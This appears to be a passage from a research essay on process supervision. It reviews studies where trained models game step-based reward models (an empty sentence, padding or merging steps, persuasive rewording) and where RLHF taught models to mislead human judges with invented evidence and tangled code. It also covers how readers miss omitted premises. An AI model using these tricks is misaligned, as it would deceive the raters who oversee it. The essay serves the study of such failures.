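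The aeroplane example also complicates the choice of step size. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for a rater to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in a single step. Lindner suggested judging an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its result after a day. Shorter steps are easier to check for danger but can be harder to check for usefulness. The purpose of an email to a bolt supplier, for example, depends mostly on the work around it, and a rater who cannot see that purpose has to rely on the agent's account of it.

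## What do models learn when their training rewards steps that look right?

An agent that has to explain its steps to a rater may have an incentive to make them sound better than they are, but this matters only if it learns to do so during training. Several recent experiments trained a model on step scores, usually given by another model, and then compared those scores with how many problems the trained model solved. The best-known experiment with human judges rewarded whole answers rather than steps, and its result is disputed.

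### High scores without right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The model's only reward came from a process reward model, and nothing checked the final answer. They did this with two publicly available reward models. The first, from the Skywork series, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used its score at the last step. The second, from the Qwen series, is meant to detect the first mistake, so they used the lowest score of any step.

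With the Skywork model, reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The solutions became elaborate but were still wrong. With the Qwen model, reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training updates and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for mistakes would not mark it down.

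These problems were very hard for so small a model. It solved only 3–4% of them, and rewarding right answers doesn't do much better. In the *VeriGate* experiments, three versions of outcome-based training on easier problems left the same model at between 0% and 3.3% on the 2024 AIME. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence that step scores stopped the model from learning mathematics. The experiment does show that a model can get nearly the full reward without reasoning correctly, and that ordinary training can produce this behavior when genuine attempts to solve the problems are unlikely to be rewarded.

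*VeriGate* also reports results on problems that the model could often solve. The team trained the model on MATH problems, using the product of the Qwen model's step scores as the reward. The trained model solved 14.2% of a MATH test set, against 39.8% after training on right answers. On grade-school problems, it solved 31.2%, against 71.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well with step scores as with right answers (61.0% against 61.7% on MATH). Perhaps a stronger model can earn high scores by solving problems correctly, but size may not be the whole explanation, because the team also trained the larger model with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

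Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the Skywork reward came from wording by having GPT-4o rephrase the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472.

gain from training = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

loss from rephrasing = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share due to style = 0.169 ÷ 0.395 ≈ 43%

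The researchers call the 57% that survived rephrasing the "content component", but it can't reflect much correct reasoning, because accuracy had stayed near zero in training. It may come from the layout of the solutions or the kinds of claims they make, which rephrasing leaves in place. The 43% figure is also rough, since it depends on how thoroughly GPT-4o removed the original style.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions, which had not been optimized against a reward model, lowered the score from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. A developer who ran only this check would have concluded that the reward model was insensitive to style. In the same series of tests, inserting unfounded assumptions into solutions lowered the Skywork score by 0.15 on average and the Qwen score by 0.78. The Qwen model was much better at detecting these insertions, yet training against it produced the emptier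 result.

### Gaming the division into steps

A model that writes its own steps also decides how many there are and where each one begins. The padding in the *ScalePRM* experiments came from a reward that mixed a verdict on the whole solution (1 or 0) with the fraction of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps ÷ all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, and the verdict is 0. The solution earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the three correct steps into nine, the solution earns 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36, even though it still contains the mistake.

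One problem asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Early in training, the model solved it in 19 steps. Later it took 39 steps, using nine instead of two to convert the numbers to base 10. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70. Such padding is only tedious when the work is sound, but in a wrong solution it makes the mistake a smaller part of what the scorer evaluates.

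This training can also make the checking less accurate. Another version of the reward reinforced only the correct steps of good solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of bad ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions kept getting longer, and the reward model scored long solutions inaccurately, marking few of their steps wrong.

A third version had the opposite effect. Each step earned +1 if correct and −1 if not, divided by the number of steps. In a solution with four correct steps, each step earns 1/4, while a solution written as a single correct step earns 1 for that step. The algorithm compares each step's reward with the average over all the sampled steps, so the single step scores above average. Models learned to put the whole solution into one step. The reward model tended to break this long step up again when judging it, but it typically marked the first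 piece correct, which was enough to earn the reward even if a later piece contained a mistake.

Models may also lose little reward for leaving out reasoning. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions and asked three model judges to rate how complete the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Their average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see which steps were missing, though its ratings are not a perfect standard either.

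### Ways of combining step scores

Many training methods need a single number for each solution, so developers have to combine the step scores. How they do this affects which tricks raise the reward. Suppose an honest solution has four steps, and the reward model gives the third, which is the hard one, a lower score than the others. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
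|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Padded with six trivial steps | the same, plus six at 0.99 | 9.14 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Doubtful step reworded to persuade | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.50 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Everything merged into one step | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One empty sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

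Adding up the step scores rewards longer solutions, and here padding almost triples the reward. Averaging also favours padding, but less strongly. Padding does not raise the minimum score, and it slightly lowers the product, which is a good reason to prefer these two rules. However, both reward merging steps if the scorer reads long steps less critically. They also give the highest reward to a solution that makes no claims, because any real attempt contains at least one step the scorer is less sure about.

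The rules also differ in how much they reward persuasion. Rewording the doubtful step raises the sum and the average by about 9%, but it raises the product and the minimum by 60%. Under the minimum, improving any other step doesn't change the reward, so training only rewards changes to the lowest-scoring step. This is useful if the model can correct that step. If it can't, it can raise the reward only by making the step look better or removing it.

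Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen model with the minimum rule, and the result is in the bottom row of the table. This run is weak evidence against the rule in general, because the model could hardly solve any of the problems and so was unlikely to write a real solution without a low-scoring step. A stronger model on easier problems might do better by solving them. Requiring a final answer would have ruled out this sentence, but a developer has to know about a trick before writing a rule against it.

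Lightman and colleagues used the product in 2023 without this trouble, but only to choose among finished solutions.

Some evidence suggests that the rule itself can cause much of the harm. *VeriGate* describes a version that credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares this with the average for other attempts at the same problem. With no check on answers, the small model trained this way solved 34.0% of the MATH test problems, compared with 14.2% when trained with the product and the same Qwen reward model. This version passes later rewards back to earlier steps, which MONA was designed to avoid, but it was tested on single mathematics problems, which leave little room for a long-term strategy.

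### The wording of wrong steps that model judges accept

Mittal and Arike studied what convincing wrong steps are like. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human raters had marked every step correct. They then had a language model rewrite one step in each solution so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. Three general-purpose models judged whether the original and rewritten steps followed. Accepting a rewritten step counted as a *false acceptance*, and rejecting an original step counted as a *false alarm*.

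| Model judge | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 looks like the best detector until one notices that it also rejected almost a third of the correct steps.

The researchers compared the wrong steps that o4-mini accepted with those it caught. Both kinds were about 12 words long, but the accepted steps had far fewer mathematical symbols (a density of 0.139, against 0.235). The accepted steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel", "substitute" and "just need", while the caught steps more often contained fractions, square roots and sums. Mittal and Arike's explanation is that a judge can check symbols against the earlier lines but can only assess whether a sentence of ordinary language is plausible.

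This comparison rests on only about 36 accepted steps from one judge. Nobody had trained a model to get these steps accepted, so they show a weakness that training could exploit, but not whether it would. *VeriGate* offers some evidence that it would. Among its trained models' wrong answers, those with high step scores were generally longer, contained more steps and overused certain stylistic words.

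### An experiment with human judges

The main evidence about people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments. The team rewarded whole answers rather than individual steps, but the answers included arguments and program code whose parts could persuade people in the same way steps can.

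The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. In the programming task, a second model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

During training, the team rewarded the models using automatic stand-ins for human ratings. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from users who compare chatbots on a public website, Chatbot Arena. For programming, people in a pilot study tested each program on about 2.4 simple inputs, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than correctness did (0.49).

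People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from a trained model. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptances |
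|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on chatbots | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval went up while correctness barely changed. The team calculated false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. The judges also tried at least as hard, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

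Even before training, the reading models invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, they sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

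The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges therefore relied more on tests, and the faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the judge's first test, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

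Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. So how misleading the models became depended on what their training rewarded.

### Why the result is disputed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code while trying to build on the experiment. They found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. When the researchers reran the training, the model chose the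 same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the three settings, based on chatbot votes, with full passages for both models. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original pattern.

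This criticism is serious, but it doesn't refute the whole result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with people. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more persuasive in the 28% of cases where it is wrong, but nobody measured this. They also found flaws in the programming task, where the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and a length limit may have encouraged dense programs. But in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect.

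In a reply in the same post, the original team argued that real raters have no time to check long sources, so withholding the passage from the reward model imitates realistic supervision. They added that cutting off long texts is common outside the largest companies. The first point is reasonable, but the critics note that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its training as standard practice.

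The reading result is best understood as applying to situations where the scorer cannot check the evidence and the model usually cannot know the answer. Training could improve almost nothing except how convincing the arguments were, and people then found the wrong ones more convincing. This is an odd way to train a model to answer questions about stories, and is closer to asking a rater to judge a step in a field they don't understand. Like the raters in Byrnes's aeroplane example, the reward model could judge only from the model's own account.

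### Training on human judgments of steps

Few experiments train a model directly on people's ratings of its individual steps. Uesato and colleagues came close with a short training run that used a reward model trained on human step labels, and the measured reasoning error barely changed. But human raters measured that error, so if the model had learned to write wrong steps that people accept, the raters would have counted many of those steps as correct.

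In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used human feedback on reasoning to train model judges, which compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. With only two choices, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. Critiques were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

The team therefore gave a judge extra reward if it chose correctly and the main points of its critique matched those in a critique written by a person. This produced more accurate judges than rewarding the choice alone. The person wrote their critique separately and never rated the judge's, so the judge could not gain by persuading them. It could still exploit the comparison between the two critiques, which another model carried out. Rewarding only the number of the person's points that appeared in the judge's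 critique tended to cause reward hacking, and a critique can raise that number by making many points. The team instead used a measure that also penalises points the person did not make.

This approach avoids the main problem with asking people to approve steps, but it requires someone who can write a good critique. It also penalises a model for noticing something true that the person missed.

### What carries over from model judges to people

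Many of the tricks that worked on reward models would fail with people. A human rater would not give full marks to an empty sentence. In one *ScalePRM* run without rules about format, a model got a problem about a morning walk wrong, then went on to solve an unrelated problem about multiplying a matrix. The reward model gave it a perfect score.

Such tricks may not work on other reward models. *VeriGate* reports a test in which a second reward model, Math-Shepherd, scored solutions from a model trained on the product of Qwen step scores. The solutions averaged 0.51 from the Qwen model but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. A model trained with *VeriGate*'s own method averaged 0.20 from Qwen and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd, although both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right. The first model had mostly learned to write steps that the Qwen model scores highly. Developers could train against several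 different scorers, as Tiwari and colleagues suggest, though that would not help with weaknesses the scorers share.

Other weaknesses do seem to carry over to human judges. Wen and colleagues used a programming reward that imitated the human habit of testing with a few simple inputs, and the programs that exploited this reward also misled people. People may also tend to accept a smooth sentence that contains nothing to calculate, though Mittal and Arike tested only models.

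Large-scale training on human judgments also usually goes through a reward model, so a model in training can exploit weaknesses in both the judgments and the reward model. Developers will notice the crude tricks and write rules against them, as they did with appended problems and needless steps, so the tricks that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

One reply is that all this comes from poor scoring, which better labels would fix. *ScalePRM* is good evidence for this. Its labels came from a model that checked every solution 16 times, with a majority vote on each step. They agreed with the researchers' judgments on 89% of steps, against 76% for a single check. The resulting reward model generated an explanation of its verdict on every step before judging the whole solution. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on that final judgment averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks,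 against 43.9% for a model trained on an answer key. Training on a model's judgment of reasoning can therefore avoid reward hacking, even without known answers. It still needed rules about format, because without them the same reward model was giving perfect scores to appended problems within 50 to 100 training updates.

More accurate step labels would not have prevented the empty sentence, because it contained no error. The problem was checking each step only for mistakes. A generally better scorer is also not always safer to train against. When *VeriGate* replaced the Qwen reward model with Math-Shepherd, which it describes as weaker, training on step scores did less damage, and the small model solved 36.2% of the MATH test problems instead of 14.2%.

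Another approach is to combine step scores with a check on the answer. *VeriGate* uses the answer check alone whenever some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong. It uses step scores only when every attempt is wrong, since the answer check can't distinguish between them. Adding this rule to training on the product of step scores raised accuracy on MATH from 14.2% to 39.6%, and the full method reached 41.6%. Adding the answer reward to every step score with a fixed weight brought no consistent improvement.

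This repair works well in mathematics, but it needs an answer key, and the tasks Ought had in mind don't have one. Developers working on those tasks would have to rely on better judging, as in *ScalePRM*, but their judges would often have no calculation to redo.

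## Do people judge an AI's answer better when they can read its steps?

Step-by-step supervision rests on the assumption that reading an AI's steps helps raters judge its work, even when they could not redo the work themselves. Researchers have tested this with students and paid online workers, either by showing them an AI's answer with and without its reasoning or by planting errors in the reasoning. The steps helped people somewhat, even on problems they could not solve. But people also relied on features of the steps that had little to do with whether the steps were correct.

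### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but would find most of these problems too hard. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided whether each answer was right. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

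The team divided them at random into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the long working text the model writes before answering, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation from another model, DeepSeek V3, which was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it wasn't. The last group read V3's arguments for and against the answer.

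| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

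Since half the answers were right, guessing would give 50% correct judgments, and the actual share is 50% plus half the gap. Even the best groups did only about ten points better than guessing.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones, so something in the trace helped them tell the two apart. This contradicts the team's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The conclusion is partly true of the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. The team also claims that only arguments for and against an answer improved readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but readers with a trace judged as accurately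 as those who saw both sides.

The team also writes that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its own figures, this share was highest among readers who saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower among those who also saw a one-sided explanation (43.9%) or a trace (41.9%).

All these differences are uncertain because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments and has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Traces could have raised or lowered the rate of false acceptances by several points. The team compared the for-and-against group with each of the other four groups on accuracy, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers. Only two of the twelve differences were statistically significant. Readers who saw both sides judged more accurately than those who saw only the answer, and they accepted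 fewer wrong answers than those who read a one-sided explanation.

Before seeing each AI answer, readers said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The value of an explanation depended heavily on which of these three they chose. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Reader's view of the problem | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | For and against |
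|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Readers who knew the answer did best with no explanation. Traces and two-sided arguments may have made them doubt what they had right, though these results probably rest on few judgments because the team chose problems that were too hard for most readers. Readers who could not solve a problem gained about 12 points from a trace but less than five from a one-sided explanation. More than half of the answers they accepted after reading a one-sided explanation were wrong.

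After each judgment, readers also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the traces. Yet V3 wrote the explanations afterwards and had no part in producing the answers, whereas R1 at least wrote the traces before giving its answers.

This feeling of understanding was closely linked to readers' verdicts, as they accepted 86.7% of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. But it only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. The published percentages imply that 62 of the 113 answers with helpful traces were right (55%), compared with 38 of the other 87 (44%). Some readers may have called a trace helpful because they had just accepted its answer. Even so, a rater who marks a step as correct may partly be reporting that it was easy to follow.

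### Showing both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier test of arguments for and against an answer in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to judge factual claims that other people had written to be hard to check, and compared explanations from ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia. ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right conclusion for 78% of the claims. The table shows the share of human judgments that were correct, split by whether that explanation was right.

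| What readers saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left readers worse off than no help at all. Arguments on both sides repaired this, but at a cost when the one-sided explanation would have been right. Whether they are worth using therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Call that share p. Switching from one side to both gains 21 points on the claims where the AI is wrong and loses 14 on the rest, so it improves overall accuracy only if

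21p > 14(1 − p), which means p > 0.40

The same calculation for Palod and colleagues' exam problems gives a threshold of about 0.36. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong, which favours showing both sides. In Si and colleagues' experiment, only 22% of the explanations were wrong, and showing both sides lowered accuracy by about six points overall. A developer who worries more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting right ones would still switch to showing both sides at a lower error rate. But two-sided arguments improved accuracy over a reasoning trace on the exam problems only if at least half the answers were wrong.

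People who read arguments for both sides must still decide which to believe. In the comments they left with their judgments, the most common method (41.8%) was to choose the more convincing argument. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking in its supporting argument but ranked him fifth in its opposing argument. Readers couldn't tell from the two arguments which ranking was true, and some chose wrongly.

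A weak objection may itself suggest that an answer is right. Palod and colleagues reproduce the arguments for and against a correct solution to an integral. The case against it lists mistakes that someone *might* make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but doesn't point to any in the solution. An attentive reader could take that as a good sign, though it is reliable only if the model is unable or unwilling to invent a plausible flaw. One model also wrote both sides in a single pass, without the chance for rebuttal that a debate would give.

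Giving readers the sources did not fully protect them either. When the explanation was wrong, readers with only Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 43% for those who also had the explanation, although the groups were too small to make much of this gap. Reading the passages took about two and a half minutes per claim, while reading the explanation took one minute. Explanations mislead people more than other forms of help when they are wrong, but their speed gives anyone who needs hundreds of thousands of labels a strong reason to prefer them.

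### Formats that readers like

If reading steps helps, a clearer layout might help more. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning, with 50 participants recruited in university classes. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, logic puzzles and factual questions with source text supplied. In the error-finding part, each person saw one problem in all six formats, and some of these versions contained a single planted mistake.

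The simplest format with visible reasoning was a plain chain of steps. Others stated a plan before carrying it out, divided the problem into ordered subproblems, applied a reusable template, or showed several chains and took a vote. (The sixth was a direct answer.)

| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Found the faulty step, among readers who named one |
|---|---|---|---|
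| Plain chain | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Plan, then solution | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Ordered subproblems | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Reused template | 7 of 50 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |
| Several chains and a vote | None | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |

In every format, readers noticed that something was wrong in at least 91% of the faulty versions. They could check these problems line by line, and seeing the same problem six times probably helped too. People who could not solve the exam problems had accepted about half of the wrong answers, with or without steps. This suggests that whether readers can check a step matters much more than how the steps are arranged.

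Lim and colleagues emphasise the mismatch between what readers liked and what helped them. Of the 50 votes for most helpful format, 24 went to plans or subproblems and 11 to the plain chain. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 31 people chose plans or subproblems and four chose the plain chain. Yet the plain chain had the fewest false alarms and the most accurately located errors. Readers partly recognised this, since they most often chose the plain chain as the format that made wrong steps easiest to detect.

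The false-alarm result is weak. There were two false alarms with the plain chain and five with subproblems, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in four even if the format had no effect. The difference in locating errors (12 of 21 with plans, 21 of 22 with the plain chain) is much harder to attribute to chance.

Readers given subproblems did not have the same trouble. When they named a faulty step, they were nearly always right, which is encouraging for *decomposition*, or splitting a task into parts that can be judged separately. But they more often failed to name any step. Across all faulty versions, readers located the error in 19 of 26 sets of subproblems (73%), 21 of 24 plain chains (88%) and 12 of 24 plans (50%).

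The formats also differed in wording, length and planted errors. For the factual questions, for example, the team planted errors only in the subproblem and template versions. Some of the trouble with plans may therefore come from the particular errors they contained.

In a separate part of the experiment, readers picked the step most important to the final answer. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for plain chains, 0.26 for plans, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates. Headings and numbered parts show how a solution is organised, but they did not help readers agree on which step the answer depended on. A rater who fails to recognise the important step may skim it while studying harmless ones.

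Other evidence suggests that structured presentation helps people judge reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed only how it appeared on screen. They had 125 undergraduates check solutions to grade-school problems, either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive displays with colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive displays. The best display drew the reasoning as a diagram, with arrows from each quantity to the results that used it.

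Nine of every ten solutions in that experiment contained an error. A student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups, so these scores partly measure willingness to reject solutions. The students also had to identify the faulty step, and rejecting everything would help less with that. They identified it for 66.1% of the errors in plain text and 85.2% in the diagram. This is good evidence that a display can help people find errors in work they understand, but each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

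The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues gave readers tools for checking the same text, such as a visible link from each number to its source, while Lim and colleagues compared texts that a model had written in different styles. Structure can make a step look orderly without helping a reader check it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a display to help readers check steps. Each step states its goal, premises and intermediate result, and clicking on it highlights the earlier steps it depends on. Users rated this display as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain, but such ratings are not strong evidence of better checking, since Palod and colleagues' readers gave their highest ratings to one-sided explanations.

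### Errors that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied which errors people notice when there is no calculation to check. They showed 800 online workers in the United States a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

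The team took reasoning that two people had checked and found sound, and planted one of three kinds of error in some of it. They created omissions by removing a sentence the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by reversing a claim so that it conflicted with another step, and inventions by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

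| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers reported errors in sound reasoning 15.5% of the time. They reported errors 24 percentage points more often when the reasoning had an omission, and over 50 points more often when it had either of the other two errors. Readers who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as readers of sound reasoning did (3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99).

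Omissions are hard to spot because readers have to work out for themselves what is missing. They can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. Suppose an AI writes that a man is lifting a bag from a café chair and that taking other people's property is wrong, so his behaviour is unacceptable. The AI has not established that the bag belongs to someone else, but most readers would supply that premise without noticing, because ordinary arguments often leave out obvious steps.

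Some of the missed omissions may not be serious failures, since Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to mention. But a reader who fills gaps automatically will fill them even when the missing premise is false. When the team used an AI model to classify a sample of reasoning from six AI models, omissions were also the most common error it identified.

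Step labels are poorly suited to missing steps. A rater can mark a contradictory or invented step as wrong, but to flag a missing one, the rater has to notice the gap and then mark down the next step for not following.

Model judges also had the most trouble with omissions, which fits the generous ratings that Mittal and Arike's judges gave to solutions with most of their middle steps deleted. More specific instructions helped a model judge catch them. It caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when its instructions described the three kinds of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. Telling it to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Human raters might also benefit from a description of what to look for, but Park and colleagues did not test that.

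Readers' reports also depended on the verdict. For each situation, the team wrote one argument for the verdict that matched the benchmark's label and one for the opposite verdict. Readers mostly shared the benchmark's moral views, so comparing the two arguments is close to comparing a verdict they liked with one they disliked.

| Reasoning | Errors reported when the verdict matched the label | Errors reported when it did not |
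|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

Readers reported errors more often when they disagreed with the verdict, in every row of the table, including the one with no planted error. Subtracting the false alarms from each column shows that they were about as good at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning whether or not they agreed with the verdict. Omissions raised reports by 27 points when readers agreed and 21 when they disagreed, and contradictions raised them by 51 and 55 points respectively. The verdict seems to have affected people's readiness to report an error more than their ability to find one. Some of their extra suspicion may have been justified, since an argument for the wrong conclusion can have a real weakness that the team's checks missed.

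Readers also reported fewer errors when an argument sounded confident. The team randomly varied the wording of each argument, using words such as "might" and "seems" in one version and "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt" in another. The versions were almost the same length. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged arguments, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

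Park and colleagues describe this as confidence suppressing the detection of errors. However, the percentages must include sound arguments as well as flawed ones, because they are too low for flawed arguments alone, which had an average report rate of about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports. The team did find the largest effect for omissions, possibly because readers who are unsure whether something is missing take "it is evident that" as reassurance.

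### What a model could learn from such readers

None of these experiments trained a model on its readers' judgments, so they can show which features made people approve of reasoning, but not whether or to what extent a model would learn to produce those features. Wen and colleagues found that training models on imitations of human judgment made wrong answers harder to catch, although their result for written arguments is disputed.

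Suppose raters in such training judged like these readers and approved any reasoning in which they saw no error. The figures from Park and colleagues suggest they would approve sound reasoning 84.5% of the time, reasoning with a missing premise 60.6%, and reasoning with an invented detail 33.7%. A model would therefore win approval most often by reasoning soundly. If it could not support one of its premises, it would win approval almost twice as often by leaving the premise out as by inventing support for it.

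An AI would also get better ratings by telling raters what they already believe. Readers reported errors in 27% of the sound arguments for unpopular verdicts, meaning those that contradicted the benchmark's label. That was almost as high as the 31% for arguments that had a missing premise but reached a verdict matching the label.

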